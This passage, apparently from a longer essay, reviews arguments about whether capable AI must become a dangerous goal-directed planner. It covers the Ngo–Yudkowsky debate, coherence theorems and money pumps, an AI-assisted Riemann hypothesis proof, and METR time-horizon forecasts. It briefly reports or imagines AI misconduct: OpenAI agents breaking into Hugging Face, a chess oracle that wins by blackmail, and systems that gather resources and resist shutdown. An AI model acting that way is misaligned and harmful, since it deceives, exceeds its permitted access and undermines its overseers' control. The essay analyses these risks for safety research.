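He thought that the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it held for the galaxy. The reasoning is the same in every version, so something else must determine whether it holds in the cases in between, and nothing in Arnold's dialogue does. Humans need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but that isn't enough to show that an AI would. Humans are badly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess.

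Several readers argued that even chess is unsafe if the planner is powerful enough. One imagined an oracle looking for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It advises the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about an affair, and deliberately loses. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system would probably do undesirable things with almost any task. But for that reason, he said, its behaviour is very little evidence about how agentic the *first* system able to do a given task will be. A program that uses blackmail may win slightly more often, but a program can play superbly without it, so selecting for superb play needn't produce a program that blackmails.

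Another reader suggested that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the world. This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't specify where the line between safe and dangerous tasks falls. In reply, the reader was asked why danger shouldn't begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky. Ngo admitted that he didn't understand the intuitions behind Yudkowsky's own line, but he found it suspicious that Einstein can do the tasks beyond it when most people can't.

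Whether a task requires goal-directed planning probably depends more on how entangled it is with the rest of the world than on how difficult it is. In chess, programmers can describe every legal move in advance, and the program searches only those. A proof may be long and strange, but a computer can check it, and nobody is trying to stop the prover. A company has customers and rivals who react, and no one can list its possible moves beforehand. Taking over a country also means overcoming people who are doing all they can to prevent it. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for well over a century, while people found large companies all the time, yet founding a large company seems to need much more general planning.

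How someone specifies the task also makes a large difference. A special-purpose trading program might earn a billion dollars on the stock market without understanding anything else, so one commenter added the condition that the company sell a product in an established, highly competitive industry. A system that can do that can outwit its competitors, and the commenter thought it was not a very big step for it to realise that it could outwit humans in general.

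On this view, curing cancer is several tasks. Predicting how a molecule will bind to a protein is close to the mathematical end of Ngo's list, while recruiting patients and persuading regulators are closer to founding a company. A machine can do the first kind of work while people do the second. Solving alignment may divide up similarly, though less neatly, because it is often hard to tell whether a proposed solution is any good.

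Yudkowsky had partly conceded this to Ngo. He thought an AI that only interpreted data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran would be more dangerous than one that did pure mathematics, but maybe less dangerous than one that did active science. However, he couldn't see any pivotal act that required only that kind of work. He also doubted that limiting the amount of real-world planning would help much, because even a little planning requires most of the same abilities. He compared this to asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine instead of a million, which would not make the task much easier. Ngo thought a system could have just a little of the ability to plan effects on the world, depending on its training data.

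### The sealed box

Byrnes's argument is about founding innovative companies and running them for years, a task that nobody could divide up in this way. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that an AI that did this couldn't be choosing its actions at random. He sees only two ways it could find the right ones. It could search for actions that bring about what it wants, or it could imitate people who already know what to do. He thinks that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation during pre-training, and that this is why they aren't ruthless.

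People have much the same brains as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, and since then humanity has invented language, science and industry with no outside source of training data to imitate. Victor Levoso objected that a perfect imitation of people could do the same, including inventing writing.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to work in and leaves them there for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks it is fundamentally impossible for language models as we know them to make the kind of scientific and technological progress in that time that humans made after 30,000 BC, and he describes what such progress would require.

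The models might write textbooks on each new science and keep them in their context windows, the text they can take into account at one time. Byrnes doubts this would work, because language models struggle with large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything they learned in training. He thinks the models would more likely need continual updates to their weights as they made discoveries. The updating process would then have to select which ideas to learn from. If it kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate over the centuries until the whole system failed. So Byrnes claims that the selection has to depend on consequences, such as whether a new method achieves its purpose.

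As the centuries pass, the original human text makes up less and less of the models' training material. If each century in the box added as much material as they started with, human text would be half of the total after one century and a tenth after nine. Byrnes says that the models' behaviour eventually comes entirely from the selection mechanism, and none of it from imitating humans.

Levoso replied that if models in the box do worse than people would, they are poor imitations of people. Byrnes largely accepted this. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning that changed him, at least not well enough to learn a subject that nobody has yet invented.

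Levoso also wondered whether competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent almost anything by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes thought they obviously couldn't. He imagined people from a century before linear algebra, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. He argued that linear algebra has so many connected concepts that nobody could absorb enough of them in an hour to add anything, however good the notes were.

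Another objection is that people also learn from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor an especially dangerous kind of planning. Byrnes answered that surprise corrects people's beliefs about what is true but doesn't determine what they should do next in an unfamiliar field. He counts deciding what to think about as an action too. That seems right, and Yudkowsky made the same point about experiments.

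Byrnes's account of present models is weaker. Levoso pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training, which should at least lower confidence that nearly all their ability comes from imitation. But this is not much of an objection to the box, because a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning is already learning from consequences.

People who hope to build superhuman AI describe the requirement similarly. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that individuals and societies accumulate knowledge through open-ended invention, so a superhuman AI must be capable of it too. Byrnes expects developers to keep working until their systems have this ability, because he puts the market for such systems at a quadrillion dollars.

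However, a moderately capable AI could be useful without passing this test. The test uses a sealed box, so nobody can tell the models when a new idea is wrong. Outside the box, scientists can run the experiments, judge the results and choose what the models learn from next. The selection still depends on consequences, but people decide which consequences count. They could do this for months or years of alignment research, though probably not for centuries of work that they had stopped understanding.

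### Planning within a project

*Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a machine that works to complete research projects, but only by doing machine-learning research with the resources it has. The machine might be able to hack into a server to get more GPUs, or steal someone else's results, but have no reason to do either. Its goal explains why it ran one experiment rather than another, but not why it ran an experiment instead of hacking the server.

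If this limited kind of planning is enough, premise 1 is very probably true. Any researcher has to choose experiments based on what they expect to learn, and choose again when the results are surprising. Memorised patterns can greatly shorten the search for what to try next, but they won't replace it on a long, unfamiliar project.

General, open-ended planning is a much stronger requirement. It means considering any method in any subject, including ways to get around the operators, and moving on to new problems unprompted. The arguments for premise 1 show that this is necessary for some tasks, mainly those in which rivals react, nobody can check the work along the way and the system must work for a long time without help. Running a company alone in a competitive industry probably requires it, but much alignment research probably doesn't, provided that people can divide the research up and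 judge the pieces.

Yudkowsky's point about cars is still a reason for caution. A machine that can work out which experiment to run may well be able to work out how to break into the server, even if it has never tried. But its reason to try would have to come from its own goals, or from developers who want it to run the whole company, rather than from the difficulty of the research.

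## What coherence theorems do and do not prove

Yudkowsky suggested homework for people who doubted him, part of which was to take an agent whose choices supposedly don't fit expected-utility theory, work out how to pump money from it, and do this a few dozen times. (Expected utility is a planner's probability-weighted average score.) In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said that utility had "a dozen mathematical spotlights" pointing at it, and that nobody knew of another idea for this class of problems with as much support.

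The coherence argument for premise 1 starts from the claim that an agent can be led into a guaranteed loss unless it acts like an expected-utility maximiser. Capable systems won't keep accepting guaranteed losses, the argument goes, so they will come to act like expected-utility maximisers. Writers usually add that such systems will have goals, gather resources and resist shutdown. The results these writers cite, known as *coherence theorems*, show broadly that choices meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility.

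### The axioms and the money pump

The standard theorem is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. It is about preferences over lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. Let pX + (1−p)Z be the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, with p strictly between 0 and 1. There are four axioms:

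- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z. Adding the same chance of something else to both sides doesn't change the preference.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

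An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that assigns each outcome a number, such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). EU(X) is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over every outcome o that X might produce. Doubling all the numbers, or adding a million to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah sees the theorem as a compact way to describe choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers determine every choice among them.

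The claim that an agent loses by violating the axioms comes from separate arguments for the axioms, not from the theorem itself. The simplest of these arguments is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 coin for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 coins. A trader offers to swap its A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and it pays each time. It now has A again and 97 coins. After 33 rounds it has A and 1 coin. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

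Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this money pump with pizza toppings, then constructs another for preferences that violate independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which doubles to 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m) and contradicts the first.

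To exploit this, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects the prize and a coin toss that decides whether the player gets to play. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the player wins the toss, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back.

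### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a much smarter agent would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. He denied that this implies anything about goals. Take any agent, write down what it would do after every possible history of the world, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

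The agent scores 1 at every step and no other behaviour scores more, so it maximises U perfectly. The same construction also works for a robot that only twitches, or one that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A". One commenter called U the Texas Sharpshooter utility function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

The money pump argument depends on what counts as an outcome. The agent has lost 3 coins for nothing if it cares only about what it has at the end, but if it cares about the whole history, it may enjoy swapping. Katja Grace (2021) argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but gives a good example of this point: a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and no one would say that the airline had pumped money out of them.

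Shah also asked people to imagine a universe without chance, which an AI could predict perfectly. Lotteries hardly matter there, so almost all that remains of the theorem is that the AI ranks outcomes consistently. If it chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. An AI would presumably be no safer in such a universe, so an argument from the theorem to a takeover should still work there. But it would be very strange if we could derive a takeover from consistent ranking alone.

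There is little disagreement about the logic. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could prefer that history to all others. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, and he grew more confident of this once deep reinforcement learning seemed more likely to produce AGI. The theorem is not evidence for his prediction, which is about developers and their methods.

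*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls Shah's argument technically sound but tries to restore the link between coherence and goals. It proposes that we call something a utility maximiser when that description predicts its behaviour better than a list of what it does. The twitching robot's utility function is just such a list, whereas "it wants checkmate" predicts the result of thousands of chess games. The test is sensible, but whether a capable system will pass it is an empirical question.

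Another way to exclude the trick is to restrict what the agent can value. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses a world in which each state and action fully determine the next state, and an agent that values only the state at some final time. Such an agent can't value twitching along the way for its own sake. The restriction is reasonable for a toy model, but it assumes what Shah said people had to argue for.

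### Options that an agent can't rank

Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument, the claim about certain loss. In a post that LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* lists beside Yudkowsky's essay, he reviewed the theorems that people cite and found none showing that an agent must either be describable as an expected-utility maximiser or risk such a loss. Dutch-book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. That theorem concerns strategies that are worse than another in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

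Having to choose between two options doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete, because it can pick one without preferring it or being indifferent. Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Somebody who was exactly indifferent between them would choose the egg plus a dollar over the album, because any improvement breaks a tie. For many people, the dollar wouldn't settle the choice. They prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but can't rank the album against either. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

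Suppose an agent with these preferences holds A+ and knows that a trader will offer it B for A+ and then A for B. It may accept both trades, because it prefers neither A+ to B nor B to A. If it does, it ends up with A and has given up a dollar for nothing.

The agent doesn't have to accept both trades, though. It can follow Thornley's rule, which is never to choose anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. By the time the trader offers A, the agent has turned down A+, which is better than A, so it keeps B. It doesn't consider B worse than A+, so by its own standards it has lost nothing.

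The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the rule forbade Y, because Y is worse than an X that the agent turned down earlier, and the only alternative was a Z worse than Y. Both remaining options would then be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X. Wentworth had earlier proposed a simpler rule, to trade only for something strictly better. This also avoids the loss, but an agent that holds A and could trade it for B and then B for A+ will refuse the first trade and miss the dollar.

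The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book of money-pump arguments, holds that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still ahead. If so, the A+ the agent gave up should not affect its choice. Thornley replied that people who want to predict AI must instead assume that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they turned down. This is doubtful, since remembering those options protects the systems from loss. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

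Shah disagreed with Thornley's claim that there are no coherence theorems, and proved a small one in reply. If an agent names a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah also acknowledged that an agent that can price every switch already has no gaps in its preferences.

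Developers may still give an AI complete preferences, for reasons unrelated to money pumps. People who compare AI outputs for training generally have to say which one they prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this leaves no way to record that two options are incomparable, and can make a fully rational person look error-prone. A system that learns to give each output a single score will have a complete ranking of outputs, even if the people who trained it did not. But this does not by itself give the system a complete ranking of states of the world.

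### A pressure towards coherence

Yudkowsky's essay is more careful than the argument many readers took from it. He notes that nothing in it is strictly a coherence theorem, and that he has shown only how an agent's behaviour looks from outside. In his main example, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert buys a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life and turns down ten $100,000 dialysis machines that would each save three, he could have saved thirty people with the same money. If no reallocation of the money would save more lives, Robert's choices fit a consistent price per life (apart from complications with very large purchases), even if the idea of pricing a life would horrify him.

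The example is convincing, but it starts with a man who already wants to save lives and has a fixed budget. One reviewer of Shah's post read Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximisation is the right way to model it. On that reading Yudkowsky is probably right, but the argument can't support premise 1, because it assumes a goal-directed agent.

Grace makes a more modest claim that does bear on the premise. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. And although an observer can always invent a utility function for a system, the system may still be incoherent given the preferences and beliefs it actually has. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then switches to a $6 one limited to evenings. The user now pays $6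 for less than the original $5 bought. If the program's goal is really for its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a rival program without the flaw will do better.

Grace expects systems to become more goal-directed as they correct inconsistencies in their preferences. An agent that is indifferent about buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades. Once its preferences stop conflicting, it can pursue what it already wanted more effectively. She doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that humans still make the inconsistent choice about the $1 million and $5 million gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. Coherence arguments may not apply directly to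 a system that has no preferences, only tendencies to behave in certain ways.

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that Shah's objection does not address how the argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning usually scores a system on later outcomes, he argued, so it penalizes strategies that go in circles. A system might in principle have an infinite preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference.

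One critic replied that this was a valid argument with two parts: outcomes are what matter to the agent, and a highly competent agent like that will behave dangerously. The critic said Yudkowsky had now supported the first part by pointing to how developers train AI, but had tended to assume it in the past. The critic also imagined a pretend stock market run by high-school pupils who don't care how much fake money they end up with and only want prices to hit funny numbers like 69 and 666. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Another reader replied that such pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded coherently.

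Developers can also grade an AI's actions directly during training. Another writer suggested a trading agent that copies a profit-maximiser's choice when that choice is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This agent would be useful and would maximise a utility function, but the function would include a rule about how to behave. However, outcomes are often easier to grade than conduct. Developers can measure profit every day, while courts may take years to decide that a trade was illegal. This difference favours Yudkowsky's prediction but doesn't make it inevitable.

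### What the prediction needs

Getting from the theorems to a prediction about AI takes at least three further assumptions:

1. The system has preferences over outcomes, meaning later states of the world, and these outweigh any preferences about how it acts along the way.
2. Training, redesign or competition punishes losses by that standard, often enough to remove the inconsistencies that cause them.
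3. Resources are limited and the system can use them for more than one thing, so a bad trade in one place leaves less for another.

If all three hold, we should expect a system to make fairly consistent trade-offs in the kinds of situations where inconsistency has led to losses. It might still have preferential gaps, because an agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids such losses and gives training nothing to penalize.

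All three assumptions can also hold for a chess engine. Its preferences are over final positions and its time is limited, but its coherent choices concern only chess. To predict that a system will plan about the world in general, we must also assume that its preferences and its model of the world extend that far. Reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks makes the first two assumptions much more plausible for today's agents than they were for GPT-3. How far the resulting preferences extend depends on those tasks and on how the system generalises from them.

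## Which abilities arrive first

Premise 2 is about timing. Even if hard, long tasks require planning, AI might do most of the work of making later systems safe before any system can plan well enough, across enough subjects, to threaten anyone. In 2021, Ngo expected roughly this order and Yudkowsky did not. They discussed several specific abilities, especially mathematics, so we can compare their expectations with what has happened since.

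### What human brains evolved to do

Ngo told Yudkowsky that "human brains have been optimised very little for doing science" and that evolution had optimised them much more for the skills people use to gain power. He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

Ngo gave his reasons in his first conversation with Yudkowsky and in a written summary afterwards. Our ancestors lived in a harsh physical world and in societies that rewarded power-seeking. The genome also passes on very little of what parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours brains that can cope with unfamiliar tasks. Training a network on mathematics or science involves much less of this pressure. Yudkowsky agreed that people had evolved under these pressures.

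Ngo also thought that people pursue goals because evolution gave them emotions and reward signals, and that without these we would be much safer but not much worse at recognising patterns. Running a company takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods, while mathematics seemed to him much closer to pattern recognition. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove one theorem to prove another.

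Ngo thought this kind of training might produce a forgetful scientist, an AI that works well for days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month. He thought it might also have very little self-awareness and not even know that it was an AI in training. Almost every organism has some model of itself, but he doubted that a network would develop one unless training pushed it in that direction. Yudkowsky thought a network easily could if a self-model were even slightly useful for the problems it had to solve. Ngo's view of self-awareness has held up poorly, since pre-training now includes a great deal of text about AI and developers routinely tell their models what they are.

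Yudkowsky counted limiting a system's memory among the obvious ways to reduce the danger, but he didn't consider it reliable. The system can still learn about the past from anything it sees that past events have affected, such as the notes that some agents are designed to keep.

He accepted "in a certain broad sense" that the ability to do science might be easier to build than the ability to take over. But he said Ngo would keep overestimating the gap until he understood what the two have in common, which is the point of the red and blue cars analogy. He also worried more about the Einstein level than the village-idiot level.

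Yudkowsky guessed that less than five years would pass between "weirdly ~human AGI" and systems that could destroy the world if somebody ran them with more computing power, though he was less sure of this than of some of his other claims. Nobody can check the guess yet, because it depends on when the roughly human phase began. If it began with the gold-medal mathematics models of July 2025, the five years end in July 2030.

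### Mathematics as a test

Ngo started with theorem-proving because it was a clearer case than science in general. He expected that an AI could far surpass people at it without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky, who made an exception for theorem-provers, thought that memory and search might be enough to prove a theorem only mildly out of human reach, such as the ABC conjecture. Ngo was thinking of a more ambitious system, one that understands mathematics more deeply than any human.

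On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. Ngo had listed proving it among his test tasks, and thought a system could probably do so without being dangerously agentic.

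Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. Several separate programs had checked the proof itself, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

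*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model found it after patient prompting by Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he decided to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right place to try them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

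He gives one example. An older argument by Stepanov proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a simpler setting than the whole numbers. It depends on multiplicity, which for a polynomial means how many times it vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because finding one would be something like differentiating them. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X steps for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected other mathematicians to be astonished.

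Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that AI did not do this alone. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and Marcus argues that a true AGI would not have needed him. Yudkowsky's imagined theorem-prover needed an outer program to direct its search, and here Alpöge supplied much of the direction. But other AI mathematics has needed far less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of work and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

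Ngo was right that AI could reach the frontier of mathematics without first becoming able to take over the world, although Yudkowsky had never ruled that out for mathematics. Yudkowsky can point out that the first system to do so was Claude, a general-purpose model that also writes software and runs as an agent, rather than a narrow prover. A correct proof isn't evidence of the goals of the system that found it, so the result doesn't show that Ngo's mathematician without real-world goals exists.

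Yudkowsky took the proof as a serious warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is well short of weapons grade but comes from a process that may get there. He expected the methods behind the proof to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has begun to study this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

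In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still much later than 2026. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions about which ability will come next.

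The proof also shows why mathematics is a poor guide to alignment research. It is more than 250,000 pages long when written out in English, and mathematicians don't yet understand it but accept it because computers have checked it. Nobody could accept 250,000 pages of alignment research that people didn't understand and only computers had checked. In 2021, Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky thought science was harder to do safely than theorem-proving because people have to understand and judge the results, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was one reason.

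### More than stacking layers

Yudkowsky told Ngo he suspected that "Stack More Layers alone" would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. By this he meant building ever larger versions of GPT-3 and training them the same way. He thought GPT-3 worked by combining a great many memorised shallow patterns, and that its training had not produced the deeper problem-solving patterns he associates with general intelligence.

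His second reason was that DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero plays better when it searches further ahead, but there was no comparable way to run GPT-3 at a greater depth. He expected the system that kills us to be one that "can get more dangerous when you turn up a dial on it".

Developers kept building larger models, but they also added the two things he had found missing. Reinforcement learning now trains models on whether their solutions work, and reasoning models can spend more computation on harder problems, which is the kind of dial he described. His doubt about scaling alone therefore looks sensible, but nobody can say whether it was correct, because no company kept scaling the GPT-3 recipe unchanged. Model version numbers don't settle the question either, since companies choose them.

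The change in training has affected some abilities much more than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning suits these fields because computers can easily check the answers. Progress had not sped up similarly on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models attempt without external tools, although Epoch had too little earlier data to be confident. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky described this order of abilities in 2021. Ngo expected understanding to come before agency, but progress has been fastest in work that a computer can check, including work that agents do over many steps.

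### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string the steps together. It therefore timed human experts on a range of software and reasoning tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. The time the experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

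For each model, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a human expert, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the model's chance of success and β is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the length of the task for a human; the model itself may finish much sooner.

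A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably complete 12-hour tasks. If β were 1, for example, the model would succeed at 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

All but the last of the following estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the later 2021 conversations and now works at METR.

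| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

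The intervals widen because METR is running out of tasks that the best models can't do. Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's January collection also had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR revised its collection in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The doubling time since the start of 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. It stayed at 196 days for the whole period from 2019, and was 131 days for the period since 2023.

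*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The models of 2023 and 2024 progressed through much of that easier range, so part of the early growth in the length of tasks AI could complete overstates how much the models improved. This problem affects later growth less, because outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

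### From twelve hours to a month

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written about the January figures, says time horizons grow roughly tenfold each year. That means they double about every 110 days, between METR's own figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

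At that rate, a model family with a horizon of 12 hours would reach 160 hours, a working month, in 13 to 14 months. That is an increase of about 13.3 times, or 3.7 doublings at 3.6 months each. Counting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the date would be around the end of March 2027.

This date depends heavily on the starting point, which is uncertain. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, the same calculation gives under 5 months, and if it was 5.3 hours, it gives nearly 18 months. With the older doubling time of 196 days, getting from 12 hours to 160 takes about two years. The 80% horizon would reach a working month later than the 50% horizon. If it is a quarter as long, as in the example with β = 1, the delay is two doublings, or about 7 months.

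Recent forecasts of AI time horizons have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that there had been fairly good arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. Progress did speed up, but there was no very large jump. Cotra's later forecast was too low. In January 2026 she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March she was guessing more than 100.

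The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* also attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and can't keep scaling up so quickly.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

A horizon of 12 hours is evidence of an ability to plan. Writing a program that takes an expert a day and a half involves many steps that depend on earlier ones, and an agent that could not notice its mistakes and recover from them would rarely finish. Ngo's forgetful scientist seemed a natural result of training in 2021, when GPT-3 lost track of what it was writing within a few pages. But developers have since trained models to persist at long tasks, at least in software, because customers want it.

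The evidence is much weaker for planning in the open world. METR's tasks mostly have clear criteria for success, and an agent can often run its own code to see whether it works, with no one trying to stop it. Someone who wants to take power has to predict what people will do when they are watching and may retaliate, and might not learn for months that an early move was a mistake.

Models did badly on the tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

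Ordinary office work may also be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. METR doesn't measure every new model, so forecasters estimate the missing horizons from the models' scores on other tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This counts against the extrapolations more than against METR's measurements, but anyone inferring from a chart what AI can do in an organisation has to explain the gap.

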